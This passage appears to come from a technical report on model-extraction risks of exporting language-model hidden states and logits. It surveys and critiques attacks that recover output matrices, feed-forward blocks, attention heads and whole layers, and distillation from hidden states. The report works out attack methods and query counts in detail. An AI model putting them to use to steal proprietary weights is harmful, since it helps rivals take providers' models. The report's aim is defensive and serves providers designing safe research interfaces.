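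The changes made the attack more expensive without ruling it out. An attacker who sees only the model's chosen token can raise the bias on another token until the model picks that one instead. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two logits, and binary search finds it quickly. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering a full output from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo this way would take about 800,000 calls. A faster variant needed only the top token's log-probability and a logit bias. OpenAI still offered both in 2025, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025).

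Zhang, Rando and colleagues wrote in a 2026 post that current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer exposed log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, which doesn't support custom temperature settings either. The temperature restriction also matters because the search by bias works best at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its top token.

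Some slightly older models are exceptions. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user got log-probabilities for up to five tokens from GPT-5.1, but for only one from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, where requests for more returned server errors. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20. Even 20 is far too few for the 2024 attack, which needs the logits of the same set of more than d tokens for every prompt. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to get those logits without a logit bias to bring chosen tokens into the list.

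The 2024 attacks therefore no longer work on frontier models. This makes an export of final hidden states and logits more sensitive than it would have been in 2023, when any customer could get most of the same information by paying for queries. Exporting them now would give outsiders information that the provider had deliberately removed from its public interface.

### A copy built on a recovered matrix

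In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could use a model's output matrix to start a copy of the whole model. They recovered the matrix by SVD, fixed it in place in a new model, and trained the layers below to imitate the target's outputs on public text. They reported that a copy with as many layers as the target reproduced 97.6 per cent of its "hidden-state geometry" and was 7.3 per cent worse by perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. The attack took less than 24 hours of GPU time, and they concluded that an attacker could do the same to a "production-grade" model.

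Their experiment does not support that conclusion. The target was distilGPT-2, an open model with six layers and 81 million parameters. The layers hold about 43 million of those parameters, judging by how much their copies grow with each added layer. Nearly all the rest are in the token table, which GPT-2 models also use as their output matrix. The attack therefore began with almost half of the model's parameters, a far larger share than the output matrix makes up in a large model.

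The attack also assumed generous access, with more than d unrounded logits per query, or at least 769 for this model. With the five log-probabilities and the logit bias that OpenAI offered before March 2024, an attacker would have needed nearly 200 queries to replace each of these.

The most puzzling results are the perplexities Gharami and colleagues report, 1,826 for the target and 1,959 for the copy. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 100 tokens, and working models of this size usually score in the tens on such text. Either the target was run or measured incorrectly, or it barely predicted the text. A copy whose perplexity is only about 7 per cent higher than the target's may therefore have learned very little.

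The 97.6 per cent is a cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. A model's hidden states can point in similar directions even for unrelated texts, so the figure means little without a baseline. The experiment also lacks the most important comparison, a copy trained in the same way without the recovered matrix, so it provides no evidence that the matrix helped. The experiment does show that someone with a model's full logits can train a student on them, but this was already known.

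### What exported hidden states would add

An attacker can learn the hidden width from a single exported residual-stream vector. If they also have final hidden states paired with logits, they can remove the unknown transformation G. In the toy example, the columns of G were the hidden states of prompts A and B, so if the provider exports those two states, the attacker knows G and can multiply by its inverse to get W itself.

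Removing G without hidden states is extremely hard. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calculates what it would take to narrow G down. The model's last normalisation step puts every final hidden state on a sphere (before the learned gains), and the output matrix stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who finds the ellipsoid knows how the matrix stretches space, so only a rotation remains unknown. But fitting an ellipsoid in d dimensions requires about d²/2 points.

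The paper estimates that fitting the ellipsoid for gpt-3.5-turbo would require 10.8 million outputs, costing more than $150,000. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, it would require 33.6 million outputs, costing more than $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The calculation would then take thousands of years, according to an extrapolation that the paper describes as a rough guide. The largest ellipsoid fitted in the paper had 256 dimensions. With exported final states, an attacker would need only 8,192 independent pairs of states and logits for the 70-billion-parameter model, and no unknown rotation would remain.

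Knowing G alone helps the attacker little, since W · G works just as well as W when the hidden states are in matching coordinates. G becomes useful when the attacker has recovered other parts of the model. Weights computed from exported residual-stream vectors are all in the model's own coordinates, so they fit together. An output matrix recovered from logits alone would first have to be aligned with them.

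Nazir and colleagues proved that about d log-probabilities determine the final hidden state up to a linear transformation, so an interface that reveals enough logits largely exposes that state. They used vectors recovered this way to reconstruct hidden prompts, and got 60 per cent of coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly right, compared with 17 per cent for the best earlier method. A provider that exports final states from conversations with a confidential system prompt should therefore assume that recipients can recover much of the prompt.

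Leaving the logits out of such an export would not fully protect the output matrix. A recipient who has the final hidden states and the tokens the model sampled from them can fit the matrix by logistic regression. Each sampled token is a noisy observation of the probabilities, so this method needs far more data than solving for the matrix from the logits, and the fit would be poor for tokens that rarely appear. The fit would be much better with billions of tokens. The simpler precaution is to leave out the final hidden state.

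Other design details depend on which sites the provider includes:

- **Layer count.** An export from every layer reveals the number of layers. A single unlabelled site in the middle does not, though a provider training SAEs on all layers, as Google DeepMind did for *Gemma Scope*, could not keep the count secret from whoever receives the data.
- **Normalisation.** The two common methods leave different traces. One rescales each vector to a fixed length, and the other also makes its entries sum to zero. Anyone who receives vectors from just after this step, before the learned gains, can tell which method the model uses by adding up the entries.
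- **Expert routing.** In a mixture-of-experts model, a small matrix called the router scores the experts for each token. Exported scores would reveal how many experts there are and probably how many run at once, which would fill the main gap in Finlayson and colleagues' estimate of model size. Without the scores, an outsider might still be able to group tokens by expert from the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward layer, but this would be much harder.
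- **Number format.** Unless the provider converts the vectors first, their rounding shows the precision at which the model computed them.

### The value of these details to a competitor

The output matrix is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, or 262 million weights, about 0.4 per cent of the total. Llama 3 70B has the same width but a vocabulary of 128,256, so the share is 1.5 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B it is about 6.5 per cent, because the vocabulary is just as large and the rest of the model is much smaller. The matrix only turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token, and the layers below it compute that state.

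Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper that providers had no need to change their interfaces, because knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), Zhao, Li and colleagues judged complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters but warned that recovering key components could still give a rival an advantage.

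The sceptics have the better case on width and layer count. Meta, Google and others publish these numbers for their open models, so a competitor already has many working designs to choose from, and it can't learn the training data or methods from the numbers. Their main use is probably commercial, since a rival who knows a model's size can estimate what it costs to run and how far its owner could cut prices. Routing could matter more if the provider had found an arrangement that no open model uses, but a rival would still have to work out why it helped and how to train a model that uses it.

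The 2024 attacks are also only weak evidence that outsiders can steal the rest of a model. They relied on the output matrix being the last step before the logits, with no nonlinearity in between that an attacker could not undo. Carlini and colleagues wrote that one more nonlinearity would break the method, and that extending it to the whole model was probably impossible. But they were considering an attacker who sees only the model's final output. An attacker with hidden states exported from inside the network may not have to work back through the upper layers.

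## Experiments that recover transformer blocks from chosen inputs

Feed-forward blocks hold about 70 per cent of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B. Least squares cannot recover these weights from a block's inputs and outputs alone. In 2026, several research groups used other methods to recover feed-forward blocks, and then attention heads and a complete transformer layer. All of them assumed that they could choose the block's inputs.

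Older attacks, including the one by Milli and colleagues, found each neuron from the jump in slope where a ReLU switches on. Most current language models lack this jump because they use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which look like ReLU with a rounded corner. However, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* that smoothness does not effectively protect a network from recovery, and other groups have since used the rounded corner itself to find the weights.

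### How curvature reveals weight directions

A function's second derivative measures its curvature, or how quickly its slope changes. A function of d inputs has a second derivative for every pair of inputs, and these form a d-by-d table called the Hessian.

For a single neuron φ(w · x), the entry in row i and column k of this table is wᵢ times wₖ, multiplied by a constant shared by the whole table. If the neuron's weights are (3, 1), the rows are (9, 3) and (3, 1), each multiplied by that constant. Every row is a multiple of the weight vector, so the table gives the vector's direction but not its length or sign.

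A feed-forward block adds up many neurons, so the Hessian of any of its outputs is a weighted sum of the neurons' tables:

H = a₁ · w₁w₁ᵀ + a₂ · w₂w₂ᵀ + … + aₘ · wₘwₘᵀ

Here wⱼ is the row of W_in for neuron j. The amounts a₁ to aₘ depend on the point where the attacker measures the curvature and on which output they examine, but the directions w₁ to wₘ stay the same.

Suppose a block has two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1). One measurement combines two parts of the first neuron with one part of the second, which gives a Hessian with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). Another combines one part of the first with three parts of the second, which gives a Hessian with rows (4, 3) and (3, 3). The attacker knows only these two Hessians. Three times the first minus the second has rows (5, 0) and (0, 0). Twice the second minus the first has rows (5, 5) and (5, 5). In each result, all the rows are multiples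 of a single vector, as they are when only one neuron contributes. The attacker has therefore found the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1).

A real block usually has far more neurons than there are measurements, and no simple subtraction isolates a single neuron. The attacker instead runs an optimiser to search for a set of directions that fits all the mixtures at once. This can work with fewer mixtures than neurons because every component of a mixture must have the form wwᵀ, which rules out most wrong answers.

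The residual connection does not interfere with the recovery, because adding the block's input to its output introduces no curvature. Hasan and Vassilev note that normalisation before the block does introduce curvature, so they inserted their vectors after it.

### Small vision transformers

Hasan and Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the idea on six small image classifiers. Each had four layers, a hidden width of 64 and 128 neurons per feed-forward block. Three used GELU and three used SiLU. The attacker knew the architecture and could send any vector into one block and read its unrounded output.

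For each classifier, the attacker evaluated the block 8,193 times around a single point. These evaluations gave the curvature of all 64 outputs there, which the attacker combined into 16 mixtures. The recovered directions had an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.919 in the GELU models and 0.940 in the SiLU models. About nine in ten directions had a similarity above 0.90. Hasan and Vassilev also tried every layer of one GELU model, and the attack worked on all four blocks.

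These recoveries are approximate, since a cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. They also depended heavily on the number of mixtures. With four, no direction reached a cosine of 0.90, even though the optimiser could fit the measured curvature well. An attacker who cannot check the true weights could therefore mistake a failure for a success. With eight mixtures, the average was 0.84 for a GELU model and 0.75 for a SiLU model, and going from 16 to 32 helped only slightly.

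To build a working block from the recovered directions, Hasan and Vassilev kept those directions fixed and fitted everything else, including the whole of W_out, to 12,000 pairs of block inputs and outputs from real images. They then replaced the original classifier's block with the finished one. The resulting classifier chose the same class as the original for 92.8 per cent of images with GELU and 95.0 per cent with SiLU. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points with GELU and 0.6 with SiLU.

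This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the rest of the classifier was the original, and its residual connection carries most information around the replaced block. Even a mediocre replacement might therefore agree often. Hasan and Vassilev give no result for a block trained on the same 12,000 pairs without the recovered directions, so it is unclear how much the directions helped. The comparison of the recovered directions with the true weights is stronger evidence because it shows that the attacker found part of the original block and did not merely imitate it.

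Their method applies only to feed-forward blocks with two matrices. The gated blocks in Llama, Qwen and Gemma have a third.

### Gated blocks from open language models

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) extended the curvature idea to this design. A gated neuron multiplies σ(g · x) by u · x, where g holds the gate weights and u the value weights. Its Hessian contains a term in g alone and a term that mixes g with u, but no term in u alone. An attacker can therefore look for the gate directions first.

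To find the remaining weights, Shi and Fu compared the block's outputs for a vector x and for −x. Changing the sign of a gate's weights leaves half the difference between the two outputs unchanged but flips the sign of that gate's contribution to half their sum. They used the differences to fit the lengths of the gate vectors and the value weights, and the sums to determine the gates' signs.

They tested this on blocks from trained language models, running each block separately from the rest of its model. For each of six layers of a Qwen model, they recovered a block that covered all 1,024 input entries and 128 of the outputs, with a median error on new inputs between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶ of the size of the output. For a Gemma model, they covered all 1,152 inputs and outputs of one block. For a Llama model, they found all 8,192 gate directions, but only for a version of the problem with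 256 input entries. In all these high-precision tests, the median error was below 1 per cent.

Real models run at lower precision. When Shi and Fu ran the target in four lower-precision formats, including bfloat16, the median error was between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent. None of the four copies reproduced every stored weight. A thief who only wants to run the block hardly needs an exact match, but an error of several per cent in every layer could badly degrade the output of a deep model. Shi and Fu did not build a whole model from recovered blocks, so their results do not show how far such errors would accumulate.

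They also say that this is not an attack on a commercial interface, because working out the block's responses from the model's final output is still an unsolved problem. An export of internal activations could partly close this gap.

### Which attention weights can be identified

Attention is easier to recover than feed-forward blocks in one respect, because an attacker can simplify its nonlinear part by sending short sequences. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single head that returns one number. When the sequence has only one token, the head gives that token all its attention, so the output is the token's value. The attacker can use such queries to learn how the head calculates values.

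With two tokens, the attacker can then calculate how the head divided its attention. If the values are 3 and 1 and the output is 2.5, the head must have given 75 per cent of its attention to the first token and 25 per cent to the second. As with exported attention patterns, these proportions give one linear equation for the product of the query and key matrices. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that about d² queries are enough to recover the head exactly. If its query and key vectors have only r entries, as in most real models, the number of queries needed is at most proportional to r times d.

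Real attention blocks have several heads, and the attacker sees only their sum. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that the weights of such a block are not identifiable in general, since different weights can produce the same outputs for every input. Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* that this ambiguity gives providers little protection. If two heads have the same score matrix, they always attend to the same tokens, so only the sum of their value weights affects the output. An attacker can therefore merge them into one head without changing the block's output. Once all such heads are merged, the block's behaviour determines each head's scores and values, apart from the order of the heads.

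Kim and Kim separated the heads by repeating a token. If a head gives one token r times the weight of another, and the sequence contains the first token once and the second m times, the first token gets r/(m + r) of the attention. For r = 3, its share is three quarters with one copy of the other token, half with three copies and a quarter with nine. Each head has its own r, so the heads' contributions shrink at different rates as the attacker adds copies. The attacker can work out each head's contribution from enough of these measurements.

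For H heads, the method needs exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries if the outputs are exact, but it is sensitive to output errors. Kim and Kim proved that the recovered weights stay close to the true ones when these errors are small enough. How close depends on the model, and they constructed a pair of heads for which small errors grow enormously. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also describes an attack that recovers several heads at once. On a model with six heads and a width of only 8, the attack recovered the parameters to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

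### A complete block in four number formats

Zheng and colleagues (current version dated 3 December 2026) report the most complete recovery so far. Their target is a whole transformer layer with several attention heads, a feed-forward block, two normalisation steps and two residual connections. The attacker sends the layer a short sequence of vectors and sees only its output for the last token. This is harder than attacking the parts separately, because the unknown attention block determines what enters the unknown feed-forward block.

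The method again starts with a simple sequence, in which all the tokens are identical. Each head then averages identical values, so its output doesn't depend on how it divides its attention, and the whole attention block acts as one fixed matrix. Zheng's team recovered that matrix first and the feed-forward block second. They could then work backwards from the layer's output to the attention block's output, and separate the heads. Finally, they adjusted all the weights together to match the layer's outputs.

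Recovery succeeded in all 72 tests, which used layers with widths from 16 to 256. The largest layer had a gated feed-forward block and 1,049,088 weights. In three of the four number formats, recovering it took 268,088 queries, or 0.26 queries per weight. The largest ReLU layer took 0.47 queries per weight. Recovery can take fewer queries than there are weights because each query returns 256 numbers, so the attacker collected about 65 numbers for every weight in the gated layer.

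The table shows how the target's precision affected the results. Errors are relative to the size of the quantity the attacker recovered.

| Number format of the target | Largest output error in any test | Worst neuron in the largest ReLU layer | Worst attention head in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
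| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.11% | 1.15% | 0.14% |
| bfloat16 | 0.82% | 3.1% | 1.1% |

The error grows by a factor of several trillion from the top row to the bottom, yet even the bfloat16 copy is usable. Low precision made the weights less exact but did not prevent recovery in these tests. Some of the 0.82 per cent error probably comes from the target layer, which rounded many times before it produced an output. A copy could predict that rounding only by repeating the same calculation step by step.

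The experiment's main weakness is that Zheng and colleagues used synthetic layers with random weights. They checked the copies on random sequences of five vectors. Training can leave a layer with neurons that point in similar directions or rarely activate, and both would make recovery harder. The Qwen and Gemma results suggest that trained weights do not prevent recovery of a feed-forward block by itself, but none of these papers shows the same for a complete trained layer. The method also does not cover positional encoding or grouped-query attention (in which several heads share keys and values), both of which Llama 3.1 8B uses.

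Most of a model's value depends on many layers working together. Zheng and colleagues describe concurrent work from November 2026 by Lin and colleagues, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers*, which recovers several layers at once. The method handles gated feed-forward blocks and the rotary positional encoding that Llama uses, if the attacker knows the encoding. The attacker separates the layers by changing the scale of the inputs. But the models were small and synthetic, and the attacker received the final residual-stream vector for every token. The experiments also used 128-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 34 decimal digits, compared with two or three in bfloat16. They show that recovering stacked layers is possible in principle, but they are weak evidence about a model that runs at 16 bits.

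Progress has nonetheless been quick. The multi-head model that Wang and colleagues attacked in August had a width of 8. By December, Zheng's team had reached a width of 256 with a model that also included a feed-forward block and normalisation. Zheng and colleagues say they used language models to help draft and check derivations and write the solver. If such help becomes routine, adapting an attack to a new architecture will take less specialist labour.

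### Query counts at the width of a language model

Hasan and Vassilev's attack evaluates the block once at the starting point, twice for each input entry and four times for each pair of entries, for a total of 2d² + 1 evaluations at width d. That is 8,193 evaluations at their width of 64, 131,073 at 256 and about 2.1 million at 1,024. At 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, it is 33.6 million, about 4,096 times as many as at 64.

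The figure of 33.6 million evaluations is a calculation, and no experiment has shown that this many would be enough for such a model. The next table applies each paper's formula to a layer with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, including its 32 attention heads.

| Method | Target | Calculated evaluations for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Vassilev | Input directions of a two-matrix feed-forward block | 33.6 million |
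| Shi and Fu, basic form | Gated feed-forward block | At least 470 million |
| Kim and Kim | 32 attention heads, seen through one output number | 2.1 billion |
| Zheng and colleagues | Attention and gated feed-forward block together | 10.9 million |

The counts differ partly because the methods get different amounts of information from each evaluation. Kim and Kim's attacker receives one number per evaluation, while Zheng's receives 4,096. Shi and Fu's figure is for the version that measures every pair of inputs at seven points, the fewest that could supply enough equations. They also describe a version that uses fewer evaluations by measuring curvature only along selected directions. The last row uses Zheng and colleagues' schedule, which gives exactly the 268,088 queries they report for a width of 256. This row does not account for the features of Llama that their method cannot handle.

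Most of these numbers are small compared with a research export. Even the smallest *Gemma Scope* dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, which is more than 100 times the 33.6 million evaluations in the first row and nearly four times what that attack would need for all 32 layers. The outputs for one layer would take up about 275 GB at two bytes per number. A limit high enough to allow SAE training would therefore not prevent these attacks by itself.

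At this scale, the main difficulty may be separating 14,336 overlapping directions rather than making the queries. Hasan and Vassilev separated 128. Their optimiser can settle on a wrong answer, and they had to run it from several starting points even for the small models. Shi and Fu separated 8,192 directions in a trained block, but only with 256 input entries. The calculation might be feasible at full size, but none of these experiments has done it.

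### Patching combined with activation reads

All these attacks require putting vectors into a block and reading its output, neither of which a text interface allows. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that block-level access might arise when a company runs the parts of a model as separate modules or splits them between machines. Interpretability research could also create such access, although none of the papers tests a research interface.

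An interface could let a researcher replace the residual stream before layer 20 with any vectors and return the residual stream after layer 20. This is very close to the access that Zheng and colleagues assume. The researcher would need to replace the vectors for a few tokens at a time and read the output vector for the last token. The interface would not need to export attention patterns, neuron activations or the separate output of the feed-forward block.

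Activation patching is often more limited than this. If an interface only lets users copy activations between runs, every inserted vector is one the model has produced, and the user cannot change one entry slightly while holding the others fixed. An attacker can still create unusual combinations of context and activation, but cannot directly make the small changes that curvature measurements need.

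Steering is more permissive. The user adds a multiple of some direction to the residual stream, usually to make a behaviour stronger or weaker. If they can set both the direction and the strength, they can make any small change they want without replacing a vector outright. Providers should therefore treat unrestricted steering at one site, combined with activation reads just above it, as chosen-input access to everything in between.

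Letting a user write and read hidden states is risky when only one block or one layer separates the two sites. If the user writes at layer 20 and reads at layer 60, the response has passed through 40 unknown layers, and only the multilayer work by Lin and colleagues addresses a problem of that kind. If the user can write but sees only text or a few probabilities, they still face Shi and Fu's unsolved problem.

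Low-precision outputs would not necessarily remove the risk. Rounding can hide the small output changes that small input changes produce, but Hasan and Vassilev recovered most of the directions from rounded outputs by making larger input changes. Zheng and colleagues used a related remedy for gated blocks, estimating the average curvature over a region instead of the curvature at a single point.

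### Recovery from natural activations

Someone who receives transcoder data under read-only access may have billions of input and output pairs for a block, but the curvature methods do not apply to those pairs without modification.

One reason is that text does not produce suitable inputs. To measure curvature, the attacker needs groups of vectors that differ slightly in one or two entries. Changing a word changes thousands of entries, in directions that the lower layers determine. Estimating the curvature from the vectors that text does produce would take a vast number of them close to the same point, because at a width of 4,096 each Hessian has 8.4 million separate entries. Vectors from different texts are rarely that close together.

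Shi and Fu's method also needs inputs that text cannot supply. It needs the output for both x and −x, and it needs inputs of very different sizes, with typical entries from 0.04 to 30, because a gate behaves differently near zero than far from it. Normalisation gives natural vectors nearly the same length before the learned gains are applied, so an ordinary export would cover only a small part of that range.

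Theoretical work on attention also suggests that learning from random examples is harder than recovery from chosen inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues contrast their simple method, which uses chosen inputs, with learning from random examples, where the optimiser can get stuck and proofs need strong assumptions. Kim and Kim compare their query count with a 2025 result by Chen and Li, who proved that an algorithm can learn to predict the outputs of multi-head attention from random examples. The algorithm's running time is the product of the width and the sequence length, raised to a power that grows with the cube of the number of heads. For 32 heads, the cube is 32,768, so the guarantee has no practical use.

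A recovery method with weak guarantees may still work, though. Training a neural network by gradient descent has few guarantees, yet it works very well. A recipient could train a network of the same shape on the exported pairs and hope that its neurons end up matching the originals.

Hasan and Vassilev used chosen inputs to obtain the directions in W_in, then needed only 12,000 natural pairs to complete their block. Doubling that number hardly improved it. This suggests that, at least in a small model, an attacker who knows the directions can recover the rest from natural data.

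Zheng and colleagues recovered ReLU feed-forward blocks with a method closer to ordinary training. They collected the layer's responses to single vectors, fitted a network with more neurons than the target, and merged the neurons that had learned the same switching boundary. Their largest tests used 160 responses per neuron. At that rate, a block with 14,336 neurons would need about 2.3 million responses, a tiny fraction of a bulk export. However, they chose the inputs to suit the task and the target's weights were random, so the neurons were well spread out and the data covered all of them more evenly than natural text would.

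A block's limited protection against read-only recovery comes from the uneven coverage of natural text and the difficulty of finding the original neurons by training, and probably not from the amount of data. How much protection either provides in a large language model is unknown, and exporting the neuron activations as well would remove much of it. A recipient who wants a working substitute may not need the original neurons, since a trained imitation has to be accurate only on the inputs that the rest of the model sends to the block.

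## Experiments that train a student model on hidden states

A rival who only wants a working substitute can train a student to imitate the model without recovering its weights. Text from an ordinary interface is enough for this, so exporting hidden states adds to the provider's risk only if they make the student noticeably better or cheaper to train. Researchers have often tested whether hidden states help, mostly while making small versions of models they already own. Their results conflict, and many of their students started from weights that an outsider would not have.

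### Losses for text, logits and hidden states

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the student is. When a student learns from text, the loss at each token is

−log q(next token)

where q(next token) is the probability that the student gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one quarter, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. Ordinary training uses text that people wrote, while text distillation uses text from the teacher. Researchers call the average loss on new text the log-perplexity.

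Logits give the student more to learn from, because they determine the probability that the teacher gave to every token in the vocabulary. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages over all positions in the text:

KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for vocabulary item v, and q(v) is the student's. Suppose a text begins "The boat drifted towards the". The teacher assigns 60 per cent to "shore", 30 per cent to "bank" and 10 per cent to "rocks", while the student assigns 40, 40 and 20. The loss is about 0.09, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Training on the text alone would give the student only one of the three words.

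With hidden states, the student has to produce similar vectors inside the network. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, give the general form as a distance between two vectors, often the squared error:

‖A · h_student − h_teacher‖²

A is a learned matrix that converts vectors of the student's width to the teacher's width. Suppose the student's vectors have two entries and the teacher's have three. If the rows of A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), it turns the student's vector (1, 2) into (1, 2, 3). If the teacher's vector is (1, 2, 4), only the last entry is off, by 1, so the squared error is 1. Training adjusts the student and A together, and the finished student runs without A.

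The map A lets the student use its own coordinates, but it cannot add information. For example, if the student's hidden state has only two entries, every vector A can produce from it lies in a plane. A narrow student therefore usually can't match a wider teacher exactly. A different tokenizer is less of an obstacle. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) pairs the positions where the two models' tokens line up in the text and applies a similar loss there.

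Training a student model on a teacher's hidden states is older than large language models. In 2015, Romero and colleagues introduced FitNets for image networks. They trained the lower part of a student to predict the teacher's middle layer, then trained the whole student on the teacher's outputs. Around 2020, other researchers adapted the idea to BERT. TinyBERT matched hidden states and attention patterns, while MiniLM matched relations inside the attention blocks. Newer methods such as *MTA* (2026) also try to match how the hidden states change from layer to layer.

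### A test at equal compute

Google DeepMind ran the most careful test on the kind of model that companies now sell. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) trained students from random weights and gave every method the same amount of computation. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 3.4 billion parameters, 34 layers and a width of 2,560. Students with 123 million parameters trained on up to 108 billion tokens of English web text, and students with 735 million parameters trained on up to 168 billion.

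For each token, the researchers stored the teacher's 128 highest logits and its full hidden state at the middle layer. The hidden state contains 20 times as many numbers as the stored logits, and storage limits were one reason they kept only one layer. At two bytes per number, that layer's hidden states for the whole text collection would fill about 770 terabytes.

Guigon and colleagues used the hidden states in two ways. The joint method added the hidden-state loss to the logit loss throughout training. The sequential method, which followed FitNets, trained the student on hidden states for the first 1 to 5 per cent of the computation and then on logits. In both methods, they scaled the vectors to the same length before comparing them, because the vectors in Gemma 3's residual stream get longer from layer to layer and a student with fewer layers cannot reach the same length.

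The table shows each method's best result for the larger student. The last four columns are error rates on tests of common sense, school science and predicting the last word of a passage.

| Training signal | Log-perplexity | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 2.639 | 44.0% | 26.1% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| Logits | 2.609 | 42.8% | 25.6% | 40.2% | 42.3% |
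| Logits and hidden states jointly | 2.608 | 43.0% | 25.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Hidden states first, then logits | 2.607 | 42.6% | 26.1% | 40.9% | 42.8% |
| The teacher itself | 2.397 | 31.9% | 22.5% | 33.9% | 37.7% |

Training the student on the teacher's logits closed about an eighth of the log-perplexity gap between the teacher and a student trained without one. Adding hidden states closed less than another hundredth of the gap. On the other tests, neither hidden-state method was consistently better than logits alone.

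The small improvement in log-perplexity may still be real. At identical settings, the sequential method beat training on logits in every comparison, though mostly where the latter had gone badly. Guigon and colleagues did not repeat runs with different random seeds, so they could not test whether the difference was statistically significant. They suggest that the first stage gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn.

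For a provider, this is the best evidence that a middle-layer export adds little to distillation, but it has two limits. The larger student was only about a fifth of the teacher's size, so even perfect training data might not have closed much of the gap. The comparison also applies only to a rival that already has the teacher's logits. Current frontier models do not return them, and Guigon and colleagues did not train a student on hidden states without logits.

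### Students that start with the teacher's weights

In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit from hidden states. The experiment was a demonstration of DMI-Lib, their software for recording a model's internal values while it runs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on half of the HellaSwag questions and used it as the teacher. They built students with 9, 18 and 24 layers by copying some of the teacher's 36 layers, then trained them on the same questions.

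When trained on logits alone, the students answered 33.8, 52.2 and 62.8 per cent of the remaining questions correctly. Adding hidden states raised these scores to 36.2, 55.1 and 64.8 per cent, a gain of two to three percentage points. The teacher scored 77 per cent, and guessing would score 25 per cent.

An outsider couldn't build these students, because they were made from the teacher's own layers. The copied layers already produce vectors in the teacher's coordinates, so training doesn't have to learn a map into those coordinates and only has to compensate for the missing layers. The test also covers only one narrow task.

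Yu, Wen and Mou measured how much it helps a student model to start with weights copied from its teacher. They distilled a 12-layer BERT model into three-layer students and tested them on MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. A student that started with random weights scored 63.2 per cent after training on the teacher's outputs alone and 72.5 per cent when it was also trained to match hidden states. A student that started with copied weights scored 77.4 per cent without hidden states and 79.7 per cent with them. Copying weights therefore helped more than matching hidden states, and matching hidden states helped much less when the student started with copied weights.

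In the DMI-Lib experiment, Yu, Xiong and colleagues recorded the hidden states once and reused them for every student. An export offers the same practical advantage, because its recipient can train as many students as they want without querying the provider again.

### Students that start without them

The nine-point gain for the BERT student with random weights is more relevant to an outsider. Yu, Wen and Mou got much of this gain even when they matched the layers in ways that made no sense. With the teacher's layers in reverse order, the student scored 69.3 per cent. When every student layer was matched to the teacher's middle layer, it scored 74.0 per cent, better than with the normal order. On a translation task, the score rose from 8.0 without matching to 18.1 with the normal order and 17.2 with the reverse order.

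Yu, Wen and Mou explain this geometrically: seen from the student's current vector, the teacher's layers mostly lie in the same general direction, so matching any of them moves the student in a similar direction. The training evidently does not teach the student to repeat the teacher's calculation step by step. A provider therefore gains little protection from hiding which layer each vector came from. On one of their six tasks, generating text from structured data, matching made the randomly initialised student worse, and they suspect overfitting.

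In *Improving Language Model Distillation through Hidden State Matching* (Dasgupta and Cohn, 2025), the benefit depended on the loss. Dasgupta and Cohn used models that read a whole text before writing a translation or summary, and mostly trained their students from random weights. They compared a learned map with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which needs no map. CKA first calculates how strongly each entry of the student's vectors varies with each entry of the teacher's over many tokens. Its loss is

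1 − ‖Σ_TS‖ / √(‖Σ_TT‖ · ‖Σ_SS‖)

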